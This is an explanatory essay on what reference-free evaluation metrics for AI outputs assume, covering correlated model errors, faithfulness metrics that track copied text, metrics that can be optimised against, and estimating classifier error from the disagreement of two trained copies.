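# What reference-free evaluation metrics assume about the AI systems they judge

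## What a score without a reference answer has to assume

A reference-free metric scores an AI system's output without a correct answer to compare it with. The more familiar reference-based metrics measure how close the output comes to a correct answer that somebody wrote or checked beforehand. An exam with an answer key works this way, as does a translation score that counts the phrases a machine's version shares with a human translator's. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) write a reference-based metric as a function F(x, y, y*) of the input x, the system's output y and a reference y*, and a reference-free metric as a function F(x, y) of the input and output alone.

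The most obvious reason to give up the reference is cost. References are expensive to write, and many tasks need more than one because, as *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) points out, the same information can take many equally good forms. For a reply in a conversation, it is hard to say what the reference should be. People can grade each output directly instead, but this is slow, and *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes developers of new AI products who have little more than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to go on. Money does not always solve the problem, since nobody can look up next year's inflation rate to grade a forecast of it today. In specialised work such as scientific peer review, the people overseeing an AI system often lack the expertise to verify what it writes, according to *Let's Measure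 Information Step-by-Step* (2025).

A metric without a reference answer has to use something else in its place, such as how often a system repeats its answer when asked again, or the verdict of an LLM judge (a large language model that grades outputs). The translation metric Prism-src uses the probability that a separate translation model gives to the output. Deutsch and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a German sentence about a man who is not ill but has a *Kater*, which can mean either a tomcat or a hangover. They searched for the translation that Prism-src rates highest and got one in which the man has "only one powerful cat". It scored −0.4, better than the −1.6 for the human translation, which says he has a hangover.

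The calculation was correct, but reading a Prism-src score as a measure of quality assumes that the translation model gives high probability to good translations and low probability to bad ones. On this sentence, the model did the reverse. A *generative assumption* is an assumption like this one about how a system or its judge comes to produce right and wrong outputs.

### Terms

*Ground truth* is the correct answer or the true quality, whether or not anyone knows it. Next year's inflation rate is the ground truth for today's forecasts of it.

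A *systematic error* is a wrong answer that recurs across samples or across models, as when a system asked ten times for the capital of Australia names Sydney every time. A *scattered error* differs each time, as when the system names Sydney, then Perth, then Melbourne. Repeating the question exposes scattered errors, but systematic errors look like knowledge because the answers agree.

Two judges' errors show *conditional independence* if, once you know the true answer, knowing whether one judge erred doesn't help you predict whether the other did. Two doctors who learned to read X-rays from the same faulty textbook fail this condition even if they never speak, because each is more likely to miss a fracture that the other missed. The definition conditions on the true answer because two good doctors agree most of the time just from both usually being right, and that agreement is not a sign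 of dependence.

*Calibration* means that answers given with confidence q are right a fraction q of the time. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about seventy of every hundred such days. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, because a forecaster who quotes the yearly average every morning can be calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

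*Reliability* and *validity* come from measurement theory in the social sciences. A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if it measures what people take it to measure. A spelling test that gives a pupil the same mark two days in a row is reliable, but it is not a valid test of how well the pupil argues. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) says that random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. Running a metric twice is enough to check its reliability, but checking its validity takes evidence from outside the metric, such as a correlation with an external criterion, one of the tests listed in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026).

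*Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that a judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it fails. A judge that passes 95 of 100 correct proofs and fails 60 of 100 faulty ones has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. A judge that passes everything has perfect sensitivity, zero specificity and perfect reliability.

### Two systems that agree on 82% of questions

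Suppose two equally accurate systems answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions and agree on 820 of them. Nobody has the correct answers. How accurate are the systems?

Assume first that their errors are independent, and write a for the accuracy of each. They agree when both are right, which has probability a², and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)², since two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same answer. So

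a² + (1 − a)² = 0.82

2a² − 2a + 0.18 = 0

a² − a + 0.09 = 0

(a − 0.9)(a − 0.1) = 0

and the accuracy is either 90% or 10%. There are two solutions because turning every right answer into a wrong one, and every wrong one into a right one, leaves the agreement exactly as it was. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, meet the same ambiguity and remove it by requiring each system to do better than chance. For most purposes that is reasonable. It is still a claim about the systems, and a set of trick questions could make it false.

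Without the independence assumption, the counts of agreements and disagreements no longer determine the systems' accuracy. On each of the 180 questions where the systems disagree, exactly one is wrong, and because they are equally accurate, each must be wrong on 90. Both are also wrong on some unknown number w of the 820 questions where they agree. Each system therefore makes 90 + w errors, so its accuracy is (910 − w)/1,000. The data allow any w from 0 to 820, so the accuracy can be anywhere from 91% down to 9%.

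| Accuracy of each system | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 820 | 0 | 180 | Errors never coincide |
| 90% | 810 | 10 | 180 | Independent errors |
| 70% | 610 | 210 | 180 | 210 of each system's 300 errors shared |
| 50% | 410 | 410 | 180 | 410 of each system's 500 errors shared |
| 10% | 10 | 810 | 180 | Independent errors, worse than chance |
| 9% | 0 | 820 | 180 | Never right together |

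Every row produces the same observed 82%. Asking a million more questions would measure that figure much more precisely but wouldn't help choose between the rows, so the 90% comes from the assumption.

The general formula makes the gap plain. If the two systems have error rates e₁ and e₂, and e₁₂ is the probability that both are wrong, then Platanios and colleagues derive

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

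which is one equation in three unknowns. Equal accuracy removes one unknown, and independence removes another by setting e₁₂ equal to e₁ × e₂. The error rates alone, without the agreement, do not reveal how often the errors coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, take error rates of 10% and 5%: independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of cases, but the same two rates allow them to coincide on as many as 5%, ten times more.

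Knowing the correct answers to a few questions is enough to tell the rows apart. Someone who looked up the correct answers to 100 of the 820 agreed questions, chosen at random, should find about one shared error if the accuracy were 90% and about 26 if it were 70%. This takes a modest amount of work, but it requires reference answers.

Adding more AI systems doesn't make their outputs enough to show how often they are right, either. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove this in *Multi-Agent Screening* for any number of AI agents that screen items for a human expert. They assume that the agents all work from one shared representation of each item, so an item's merit can affect their outputs only through that representation. The outputs then depend on how the agents respond to the representation, not on how often items with that representation are in fact good, so the truth can vary while every output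 stays the same. In their example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers. Unless the reviewers err independently, those nominations are just as consistent with an expert who would accept all 200, or none, as with one who would accept 120.

If every judge on a panel overrates an answer by the same amount, the average score is too high by that amount, and the disagreement between judges does not change. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that detecting such an error requires an outside reference point or a further assumption. The shared error can be large. *Wrong Together* (2026), which tests models that simulate users, found that 58% of the variance in error was common to all the simulators, and averaging over them does not remove that part.

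### How often errors coincide in practice

Independent errors can't safely be assumed for large language models, because their errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions, looking only at cases where two models were both wrong. Models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the real pairs agreed about 60% of the time. Some of this excess probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option attracts people too, but the errors are not independent whatever the cause. Accurate models also shared more of their errors than weak ones did, even across different companies and architectures. If that trend holds, the independence assumption will become less accurate as the systems improve.

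Results are similar in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, each reworded or rearranged in several ways. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the items they had in common, 3.54 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. The odds of an error were about eight times higher among inconsistent answers, but 60% of all wrong answers still scored at least 0.8 on a consistency scale from 0 to 1.

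Sometimes the assumption holds well enough. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports a test in which four models, in eight configurations, read which way the symbols on eye charts faced. The rate at which a configuration agreed with the majority had a 0.998 correlation with its accuracy. One configuration, for example, agreed with the majority 44.2% of the time and was right 43.0% of the time. Agreement tracked accuracy because the most common reading was correct on most charts. On one chart, every symbol pointed right, and the consensus was correct because the models shared a habit of answering "right". Establishing either of these facts required the answer key.

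### Reference answers rest on assumptions too

A reference-based score assumes that the reference is correct and that an output close to it is good. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) collects cases where the second assumption fails. A metric that counts shared words gives a lower score to an accurate paraphrase, and in one comparison of news summaries, a standard overlap score matched human ratings of faithfulness better after freelance writers supplied new references.

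References can also be wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of the error cases they audited to the benchmarks themselves. In many of those cases, the model had solved the problem and the reference solution was mistaken.

The experts who would write the answer key disagree on some questions. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when they disagree enough, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random. The human experts who compared chatbot answers for MT-Bench, a widely used test set, agreed about 80% of the time, and *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) notes that this figure alone does not show whether their labels are a concern. The 82% figure above likewise revealed little about the two systems.

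A generative assumption is harder to check, however, than the assumption that a reference solution is correct. A physicist who doubts a reference solution can rework that one problem, but a generative assumption covers how a system behaves over a whole class of questions, so testing it requires a sample of those questions with trusted answers.

### Four questions to put to a score

These apply to any reference-free metric. Prism-src, the translation metric that preferred the cat, serves as the example.

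1. *What did somebody observe?* Machine translations got high scores. From German to English, only one of the competing systems that Deutsch and colleagues examined scored below the human translation.
2. *What must be true of the system, or of its judge, for the score to mean quality?* The translation model behind Prism-src must give higher probability to better translations, including translations better than its own.
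3. *How did anyone test that?* Deutsch and colleagues searched for the translations with the highest Prism-src scores and then scored those with BLEURT, which compares a translation with a human reference. Having people re-grade everything would have cost too much, so the test relies on a second metric with flaws of its own.
4. *How far does the score move when the assumption is false?* The translations that came top under Prism-src were about average under BLEURT.

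## Summary faithfulness scores that tracked copied words

A summary is faithful if the article it summarises supports everything in it. A reference-free metric seems suited to checking this because it can compare the summary with the article. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) tested two leading faithfulness metrics of the time, FactCC and DAE. Both ranked summarisation systems about as well as a simple measure of how much each system copied from the article, but they did worse than chance on systems that rephrased the article faithfully.

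### How FactCC and DAE work

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, wanted to train a model to spot unfaithful summaries, but nobody had a large set of summaries marked right or wrong. They made training examples instead by altering single sentences from news articles. Translating a sentence into another language and back gave a paraphrase, which they labelled correct. If they swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added "not", they labelled the result incorrect. They trained their model, FactCC, on about a million of these examples to predict whether an article supports a sentence. On 503 sentences from real summarisers, which the team labelled by hand, FactCC reached 74% accuracy with both classes weighted equally. Guessing would get 50%, and similar models trained on general inference and fact-checking data got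 about 52%.

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) uses dependency arc entailment (DAE) to check a summary one grammatical link at a time. In "the company sued the bank", one link makes the company the subject of "sued" and another makes the bank its object. If the article says that the bank sued the company, it supports neither link, and one unsupported link is enough to make the summary unfaithful.

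Kryściński and colleagues trained FactCC on altered single sentences. They explicitly assumed that these were a reasonable imitation of the output of summarisers in 2019, which mostly paraphrased single sentences and short passages. When they reviewed FactCC's mistakes, they found that most involved common-sense errors, which are easy for people to spot but hard to generate by rule.

### Density, a measure of copying

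Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, measure copying with a quantity called *density*. It finds the segments of a summary that also appear word for word in the article, squares their lengths, adds up the squares and divides by the number of words in the summary:

density = (ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² + …) / n

A ten-word summary with copied segments of three and four words has a density of (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. Squaring the segment lengths gives longer segments more weight. Ten words copied as one sentence give a density of 10, while the same ten words taken from ten different places give a density of 1.

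Copied text is usually faithful, so density often goes together with faithfulness. But it can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. Durmus and colleagues call a feature like this a *spurious correlate*, and define it using two sets of data. Let H(x, y) be the human rating of output y for input x. A feature S(x, y) is a spurious correlate if it correlates with H on the data used to validate a metric, but not on a carefully constructed test set. A metric F is spuriously correlated with S if

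1. F correlates highly with H on the validation data but not on the test set, and
2. F still correlates with S on the test set.

The second condition excludes metrics that simply stop working on new data. For example, if the data used to validate a metric for chatbot reply quality contain only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense, a grammar checker will appear to measure reply quality very well.

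### Ratings of 16 summarisers

Durmus and colleagues used existing human ratings of 16 summarisers on CNN/DM, a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Across individual summaries, FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density. DAE's scores correlated at 0.38 with the ratings and 0.76 with density. Density matched the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC did.

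They then measured how often each metric agreed with the human ratings on which of two systems was more faithful. They did this for all pairs of systems, and again for pairs within an "abstractive faithful" group, where each system had a human rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30. This group included the best summarisers of the time.

| Score | Correlation with density | Correct, all pairs | Correct, faithful systems that rephrase |
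|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 1 | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 0.59 | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 0.76 | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 0.28 | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Among the faithful systems that rephrase, FactCC and DAE gave the higher score to the system people rated lower more often than to the one they rated higher, even though the results for all pairs suggest that both metrics work. Density was right on only 40% of these pairs, so in most of them people gave the higher rating to the system that copied less. The percentages are uncertain because sixteen systems make only 120 pairs, and this group makes fewer. The human ratings in the group were also close together, but noise in the ratings would tend to pull accuracy towards 50%, not below it.

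The last row of the table is better evidence that a metric relies on copying than a correlation with density, which doesn't prove it. Durmus and colleagues trained a new model on FactCC's artificial data and added a second component to predict density from the model's internal representation. Training rewarded correct judgements of faithfulness while adjusting the representation to make the density prediction fail. Discouraging the use of density in this way raised accuracy on the difficult group of pairs to 59%, from 27.7% for the same model without the second component, though 59% is still not far above chance.

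Scores for chatbot replies also tracked copying. One metric, built to judge whether a Wikipedia passage supports a chatbot's reply, produced scores that had a correlation of 0.37 with human judgements and 0.51 with density.

### Why better summarisers broke the metrics first

Using FactCC or DAE on a new summariser assumes that it makes mistakes in the same way as the summarisers in the validation data. A simple model shows what happens when this is false. Suppose a summariser copies a share c of its sentences, always correctly, and gets a fraction r of the others wrong. The share of its sentences that are wrong is then

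r(1 − c)

If every summariser makes errors in 20% of the sentences it writes itself (r = 20%) and none in the sentences it copies, the one that copies more is always more faithful. A system that copies 80% of its sentences gets 4% of all its sentences wrong, and one that copies 40% gets 12% wrong. A metric that only measures copying would rank these systems perfectly by faithfulness.

A third summariser might copy 20% of its sentences and get only 2% of the rephrased ones wrong. It would then get 1.6% of all its sentences wrong, making it the most faithful of the three, but the metric would rank it last. The metric worked for the first two because they had the same r, the error rate on rephrased sentences. Better rephrasing lowers r, so the metric fails on the systems that have improved most.

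Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) found a similar decline in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* when they combined nine sets of human annotations and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. On CNN/DM, the balanced accuracy of faithfulness metrics was about ten points lower for the newest group than for the oldest. DAE fell from 69.7% to 59.4%, and QAFactEval, which generates and answers questions about the text, fell from 80.3% to 61.6%. The oldest systems had written 2,166 of the 3,100 CNN/DM test summaries, so an average over all of them mostly measured how well a metric caught errors that newer systems no longer made.

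The results were mixed on XSum, a collection whose summaries rephrase more heavily. Some metrics did best there when judging summaries from the newest systems. Copying may have been a weaker guide to faithfulness on XSum even before those systems.

Metrics that use a reference answer can have this problem too. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) discusses a machine translation competition in which the correlation between leading metrics and human ratings was as high as 0.9 across all systems, but sometimes negative among the four best. A few very bad systems can produce a high correlation by themselves, since almost any metric will rank them last.

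### Metrics as text generators

Deutsch and colleagues have a more general objection to reference-free metrics. A translation system gives scores to possible translations and outputs one with a high score. A reference-free metric F(x, y) also gives scores to possible translations, using the same input, so it can serve as a translation system too:

best output for x = the y that maximises F(x, y)

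No other system can beat this one on F. If researchers measured progress by F, they would already know the winner, and the remaining work would be finding high-scoring outputs more efficiently. A system can't search this way for outputs that score well on a reference-based metric, because it has no access to the reference while translating.

Outputs that score highly are easy to find in practice. COMET-QE is a metric trained to predict human ratings of translations. Deutsch and colleagues had an existing German-to-English system produce several candidates for each sentence, and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. The chosen translations averaged 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best competing system. For QuestEval, a summarisation metric, they built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever article sentence raised the score most. These summaries got the highest QuestEval scores in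 both datasets, but in one dataset they were among the worst by overlap with human-written summaries.

They also argue that such metrics give higher scores to outputs that resemble what the metrics themselves would generate. They took the output that each metric scored highest, used it in place of a human reference, and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to it. This similarity had an average correlation of 0.95 with the systems' Prism-src scores, 0.92 with their COMET-QE scores and 0.88 with their QuestEval scores. If scoring well means resembling the output that the metric scores highest, a system that produces something better will lose points for being different. LLM judges that rate their own answers higher raise a similar concern.

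However, a perfect metric would also be a text generator in this sense, since true quality depends only on the input and the output. Maximising such a metric would do no harm, because the harm comes from a metric's errors, which a search for high scores will find. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, since two scores that both track quality will correlate with each other. Agrawal and colleagues had earlier found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too high because their output resembled its own. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if that study didn't find that it harmed the rankings.

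They recommend collecting human references to measure progress and using reference-free metrics only for diagnosis. For faithfulness, they acknowledge that a reference has no obvious benefit but don't offer an alternative.

### Translation and summarisation metrics since 2022

The worry about optimisation still applies to translation. Developers now use quality metrics to filter training data and to choose between candidate translations. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) found that this distorts the scores of individual translations, even when the final evaluation uses a related metric that nobody optimised directly. The organisers of WMT25, the 2025 round of the main machine translation competition, warned that their provisional automatic ranking might favour systems that choose between candidates this way. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation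 Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) said that a ranking based on human evaluation would replace it.

The advice to collect human references holds up less well now. Deutsch and colleagues treated low scores for human translations as a sign of bias, because in 2022 the human translation was very likely better. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined the competition's expert annotations and found that a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Depending on the pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error. A metric that scores a machine translation above the reference may therefore now be right.

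References are still useful. In the *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), large language models ranked whole systems well, but older reference-based metrics did better on individual segments.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) extended the density test to newer summarisation metrics in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* They trained a small classifier to predict human faithfulness labels from surface features such as word overlap, and called a summary hard if the classifier was confidently wrong about it. All six metrics did worse on hard summaries than on easy ones. Adding a sentence with no factual content to a summary raised the scores of several metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error did.

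The metric most robust to such edits was a prompt asking GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, to rate the summary. This metric assumes instead that the model checks the summary against the article, not against facts learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with articles altered to contradict well-known facts, and the assumption mostly held. The model rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered articles.

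Newer judges have also improved on difficult summaries. *FaithBench* (2024) collects summaries by ten modern language models that automatic detectors disagreed about, and the detectors it tested were right only about half the time. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84% balanced accuracy on this set, using a new way of prompting OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge. Neither figure measures how well the methods do on ordinary summaries.

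### Grammar correction

On a standard benchmark that ranks 14 grammar correction systems, most of the correlations between reference-free metrics and human judgement were above 0.9. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025), in *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, point out that relying on these figures means assuming every system is making a reasonable attempt to correct the text. They built four systems that made no such attempt and compared them with ten real ones, including the best available. On most of the metrics, one of these four came first. On SOME, for example, the top one scored 1.013, and the best real system scored 0.846.

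An honest developer wouldn't submit such a system, so the correlations may still be a fair guide when every entry is a real attempt. We can infer little from them about outputs that someone has selected or trained to score well. Goto and colleagues found that averaging the rankings from several metrics lowered the worthless systems' ranks, because a system that exploited one metric usually didn't score well on the others. But in their results, one worthless system still came fifth of 14 when they averaged three metrics, and another came sixth when they averaged nine.

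### Question answering with retrieved documents

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant passages and writes an answer from them. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, tested metrics from four software libraries on one such system, which answers questions in French about a telecoms business. Two people rated its answers to 96 questions, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.85.

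Metrics that checked an answer only against the retrieved passages correlated weakly with these ratings, which makes sense because an answer can be faithful to the wrong passage. Scores from the RAGChecker library, which use the reference answer, correlated very strongly. DeepEval's "contextual precision" did well at judging the retrieval step alone. It needs the reference answer but doesn't need the passages that the annotators had chosen, and it had a correlation above 0.5 with recall, the share of those passages that the system had found.

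Reference-free metrics have done better elsewhere. *Lexara-RF* (2026) tests them on agents that answer questions about data using charts. On 11 of 13 aspects of quality, their agreement with human ratings did not differ significantly from that of reference-based versions, and on the other two the gap was only about 0.04. This doesn't prove the two kinds equally good, but a reading of 36 responses on which they disagreed most found few true errors. *ragR* (2026) reports that automatic RAG scores came within 0.09 of the average human score in 10 of 12 comparisons, each with 30 questions. In two of its three experiments, however, the annotators gave every answer full marks for relevance, so those experiments couldn't show whether the relevance score can detect an irrelevant answer.

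Brabant is also cautious about the good results, because they come from a study of a single system. A metric that estimated how easy each question is, without using the answer, would correlate with the human ratings because easy questions tend to get better answers. But it would give every system the same score, so it would be useless for choosing between them. Brabant recommends testing metrics on at least two systems, chosen to represent the ones that people will later use the metric on.

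Translation researchers have built metrics like the one Brabant imagines. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes "sentinel" metrics, which were trained on human ratings but deliberately given too little information. One receives only the source sentence, so it must give every translation of that sentence the same score. It ranked 25th under three ways of comparing metrics with human ratings, but 13th under a fourth. Another sentinel receives only the translation, so it can't measure whether the meaning is right, yet it ranked as high as sixth. A developer validating a new metric can run the same check by including a deliberately inadequate one, as Durmus and colleagues did with density.

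## Predicting error from the disagreement of two trained copies

Another way to estimate a system's error rate without correct answers is to train the system twice and measure how often the two copies disagree on new inputs. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) compared pairs of image classifiers that differed only in the random choices made during training. The share of new images on which two copies disagreed was roughly the share that each got wrong. The estimate is accurate if the copies' votes are calibrated on the new images, but in some tests on unfamiliar kinds of image it was wrong by more than 40 percentage points.

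### Two training runs

A neural network starts training with random weights and sees its training examples in a random order, so two runs of the same program on the same data produce slightly different classifiers. Jiang and colleagues trained such pairs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They trained the networks until they classified all or nearly all of the training images correctly, so accuracy on those images didn't indicate the error rate on new ones.

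If two copies are each wrong on a fraction e of the images, they could disagree on anywhere from none of the images, if they make identical mistakes, to 2e of them, if they make mistakes on different images. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that copies trained on separate sets of images disagreed at a rate close to e. Jiang and colleagues found only slightly less disagreement between copies trained on the same images, though one would expect much less.

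They also tested the method on PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For the PACS results below, they took networks already trained on a large photo collection, trained them further on one style and tested them on another.

| Copies trained on | Tested on | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, separate images | CIFAR-10 | 34.1% | 35.4% |
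| CIFAR-10, same images, different starting weights | CIFAR-10 | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100, separate images | CIFAR-100 | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-100, same images, different starting weights | CIFAR-100 | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Art | Sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |

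Disagreement also tracked smaller differences between networks. Across CIFAR-10 networks with different widths, learning rates and other settings, it explained at least 94% of the variation in test error. Part of this close fit came from mixing networks trained with and without artificially altered images. Within one of those groups, disagreement explained as little as 73% of the variation. In one experiment, the estimate from a single pair differed from the actual error rate by about 11% of that rate on average, and using four pairs reduced the difference to about 3%.

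In the earlier example of two systems that agree on 82% of 1,000 yes/no questions, this method would estimate an error rate of 18%. The assumption of independent errors gave 10%. With an 18% error rate, each system makes 180 errors and shares 90 of them with the other. For yes/no questions, then, the method assumes that two copies share exactly half of their errors.

### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

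Consider all the copies that a training program could produce. For a given image, let p_k be the share of these copies that choose class k. Two copies picked at random both choose class k with probability p_k², so

expected disagreement = 1 − E[Σ p_k²]

where Σ adds up the classes and E averages over images. A copy is right when it chooses the true class Y, so

expected error = 1 − E[Σ P(Y = k) p_k]

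where P(Y = k) is the probability that the image's true class is k. The only difference is that the second formula has P(Y = k) in place of one of the p_k. The two rates are equal if a copy matches the truth as often as it matches another copy.

Jiang and colleagues prove that this happens when the copies are calibrated in aggregate. This condition covers all possible pairs of an image and a class. For every q, among the pairs where a fraction q of the copies choose that class for that image, the class must be the true one in a fraction q of the pairs.

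Suppose a group contains m pairs. The class is true in qm of them, and a share q of the copies chooses it each time, so the group adds q × qm = q²m to the total of P(Y = k) p_k. Each of the m pairs also adds q² to the total of p_k², which again makes q²m. Adding up all the groups gives

E[Σ P(Y = k) p_k] = E[Σ p_k²]

and therefore the expected error equals the expected disagreement.

For example, suppose that for each of 100 images, 20% of copies choose class A and 80% choose class B. If the copies are calibrated, 20 of the images are A and 80 are B. Two copies disagree on an image with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. A copy has an 80% chance of being wrong on each A image and a 20% chance on each B image, so its average error rate is also 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

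The error on any one of these images is either 80% or 20%, never 32%, so the rates match only on average. Nakkiran and Bansal also found many images with more disagreement than error, and many with less. This doesn't fit a simpler explanation they had considered, in which every copy gets the easy images right and guesses at random on the hard ones, because disagreement would then equal error on each image.

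Calibration is sufficient but not necessary for disagreement to match error. Jiang and colleagues construct an example in which the votes are miscalibrated in two groups of images and the effects cancel exactly. A close match between disagreement and error on one labelled dataset therefore doesn't prove that the copies are calibrated.

### When the votes are not calibrated

The gap between the two rates can't exceed a quantity that Jiang and colleagues call the class-aggregated calibration error. For each group of pairs, take the difference between q and the fraction of pairs in which the class is true, ignoring the sign. Multiply it by the number of pairs in the group, add up the groups and divide by the number of images. Then

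|expected disagreement − expected error| ≤ calibration error

because each group contributes only q times its difference to the gap, and q is at most 1.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give an example of how large the gap can be. A model again gives class A a probability of 0.2 and class B a probability of 0.8, but now A is the true class 70% of the time. If the model picks its answers with those probabilities, its accuracy is

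0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38

If its probabilities were correct, the accuracy would be 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Disagreement is one minus this predicted accuracy, so it gives an error estimate of 32% when the actual error is 62%.

If class A is the correct class with probability t, the same calculation gives an error of 0.2 + 0.6t, but the disagreement doesn't depend on t.

| How often A is true | Disagreement | Error |
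|---|---|---|
| Never | 32% | 20% |
| 20% of the time (calibrated) | 32% | 32% |
| 50% of the time | 32% | 50% |
| 70% of the time | 32% | 62% |
| Always | 32% | 80% |

In Kirsch and Gal's example, the probabilities for A and B are each off by 0.5, so the calibration error is 1.0 and the bound allows any gap. The actual gap is 0.30. The bound was also loose in the experiments. For CIFAR-100 copies with different starting weights, the calibration error was 0.38 and the gap was 0.09. For copies trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, the calibration error was 1.07, so the bound again allowed any gap.

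### Checking calibration takes labels

Kirsch and Gal object that the method is circular. Expected disagreement is the error rate predicted from the votes, and that prediction is right only if the votes are calibrated on the new data. Checking calibration requires labels for that data, and anyone with the labels can count the errors directly.

One way around this would be to measure calibration on labelled data and assume it stays the same on other data. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used test images from CIFAR-10 and from CINIC-10, which adds pictures of the same categories from another source. They started with the images on which the networks agreed most. As they added images with more disagreement, all three of their measures of calibration got worse on both datasets, and calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10. They found the same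 pattern on PACS and on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. This is a serious problem for the method, because people most need a reliable estimate when the copies disagree a lot.

However, disagreement predicted error better than expected from the calibration measures. As Kirsch and Gal included more difficult images, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off. They accept that this pattern is real, but say that the proposed calibration measures don't explain it.

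After seeing a draft of the critique, Jiang and colleagues added a caveat to the final version of their paper. They acknowledge that they can't say when to expect good calibration, and that using labelled data to check it "would defeat the purpose" of the method. They suggest that people may be able to assume good calibration when the new data come from the same source as the training data. Their CIFAR and SVHN results support this, but in that situation a developer can also measure the error on labelled examples held out from training, so the main advantage of using disagreement is that those examples can be used for training instead.

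Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023) extended the calibration argument to individual images in their paper *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*. For each image, they measured how far the networks' average prediction was from the truth (the squared bias) and how much individual predictions varied around that average (the variance). In large networks, the two were about equal for images classified correctly. For misclassified images, the variance was smaller than the squared bias, so the spread of the predictions understated their error. Small networks didn't show this pattern.

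### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no calculation can estimate accuracy without some assumption like calibration. Even if we know everything about the labelled training data and have unlimited unlabelled examples of the new data, we can work out any given classifier's accuracy on the new data only if this information, together with our assumptions about what has changed, leaves just one possibility for how the labels depend on the inputs.

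The proof supposes that the labels could depend on the inputs in either of two ways. Wherever the two differ, we can design a classifier to choose the label that is less likely under the first than under the second. This classifier has a higher error rate under the first, but the unlabelled data look identical in both cases, so no method can determine which error rate is correct. If we knew how the labels depend on the inputs, we would also know the best possible classifier. Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is in general as hard as finding the best one.

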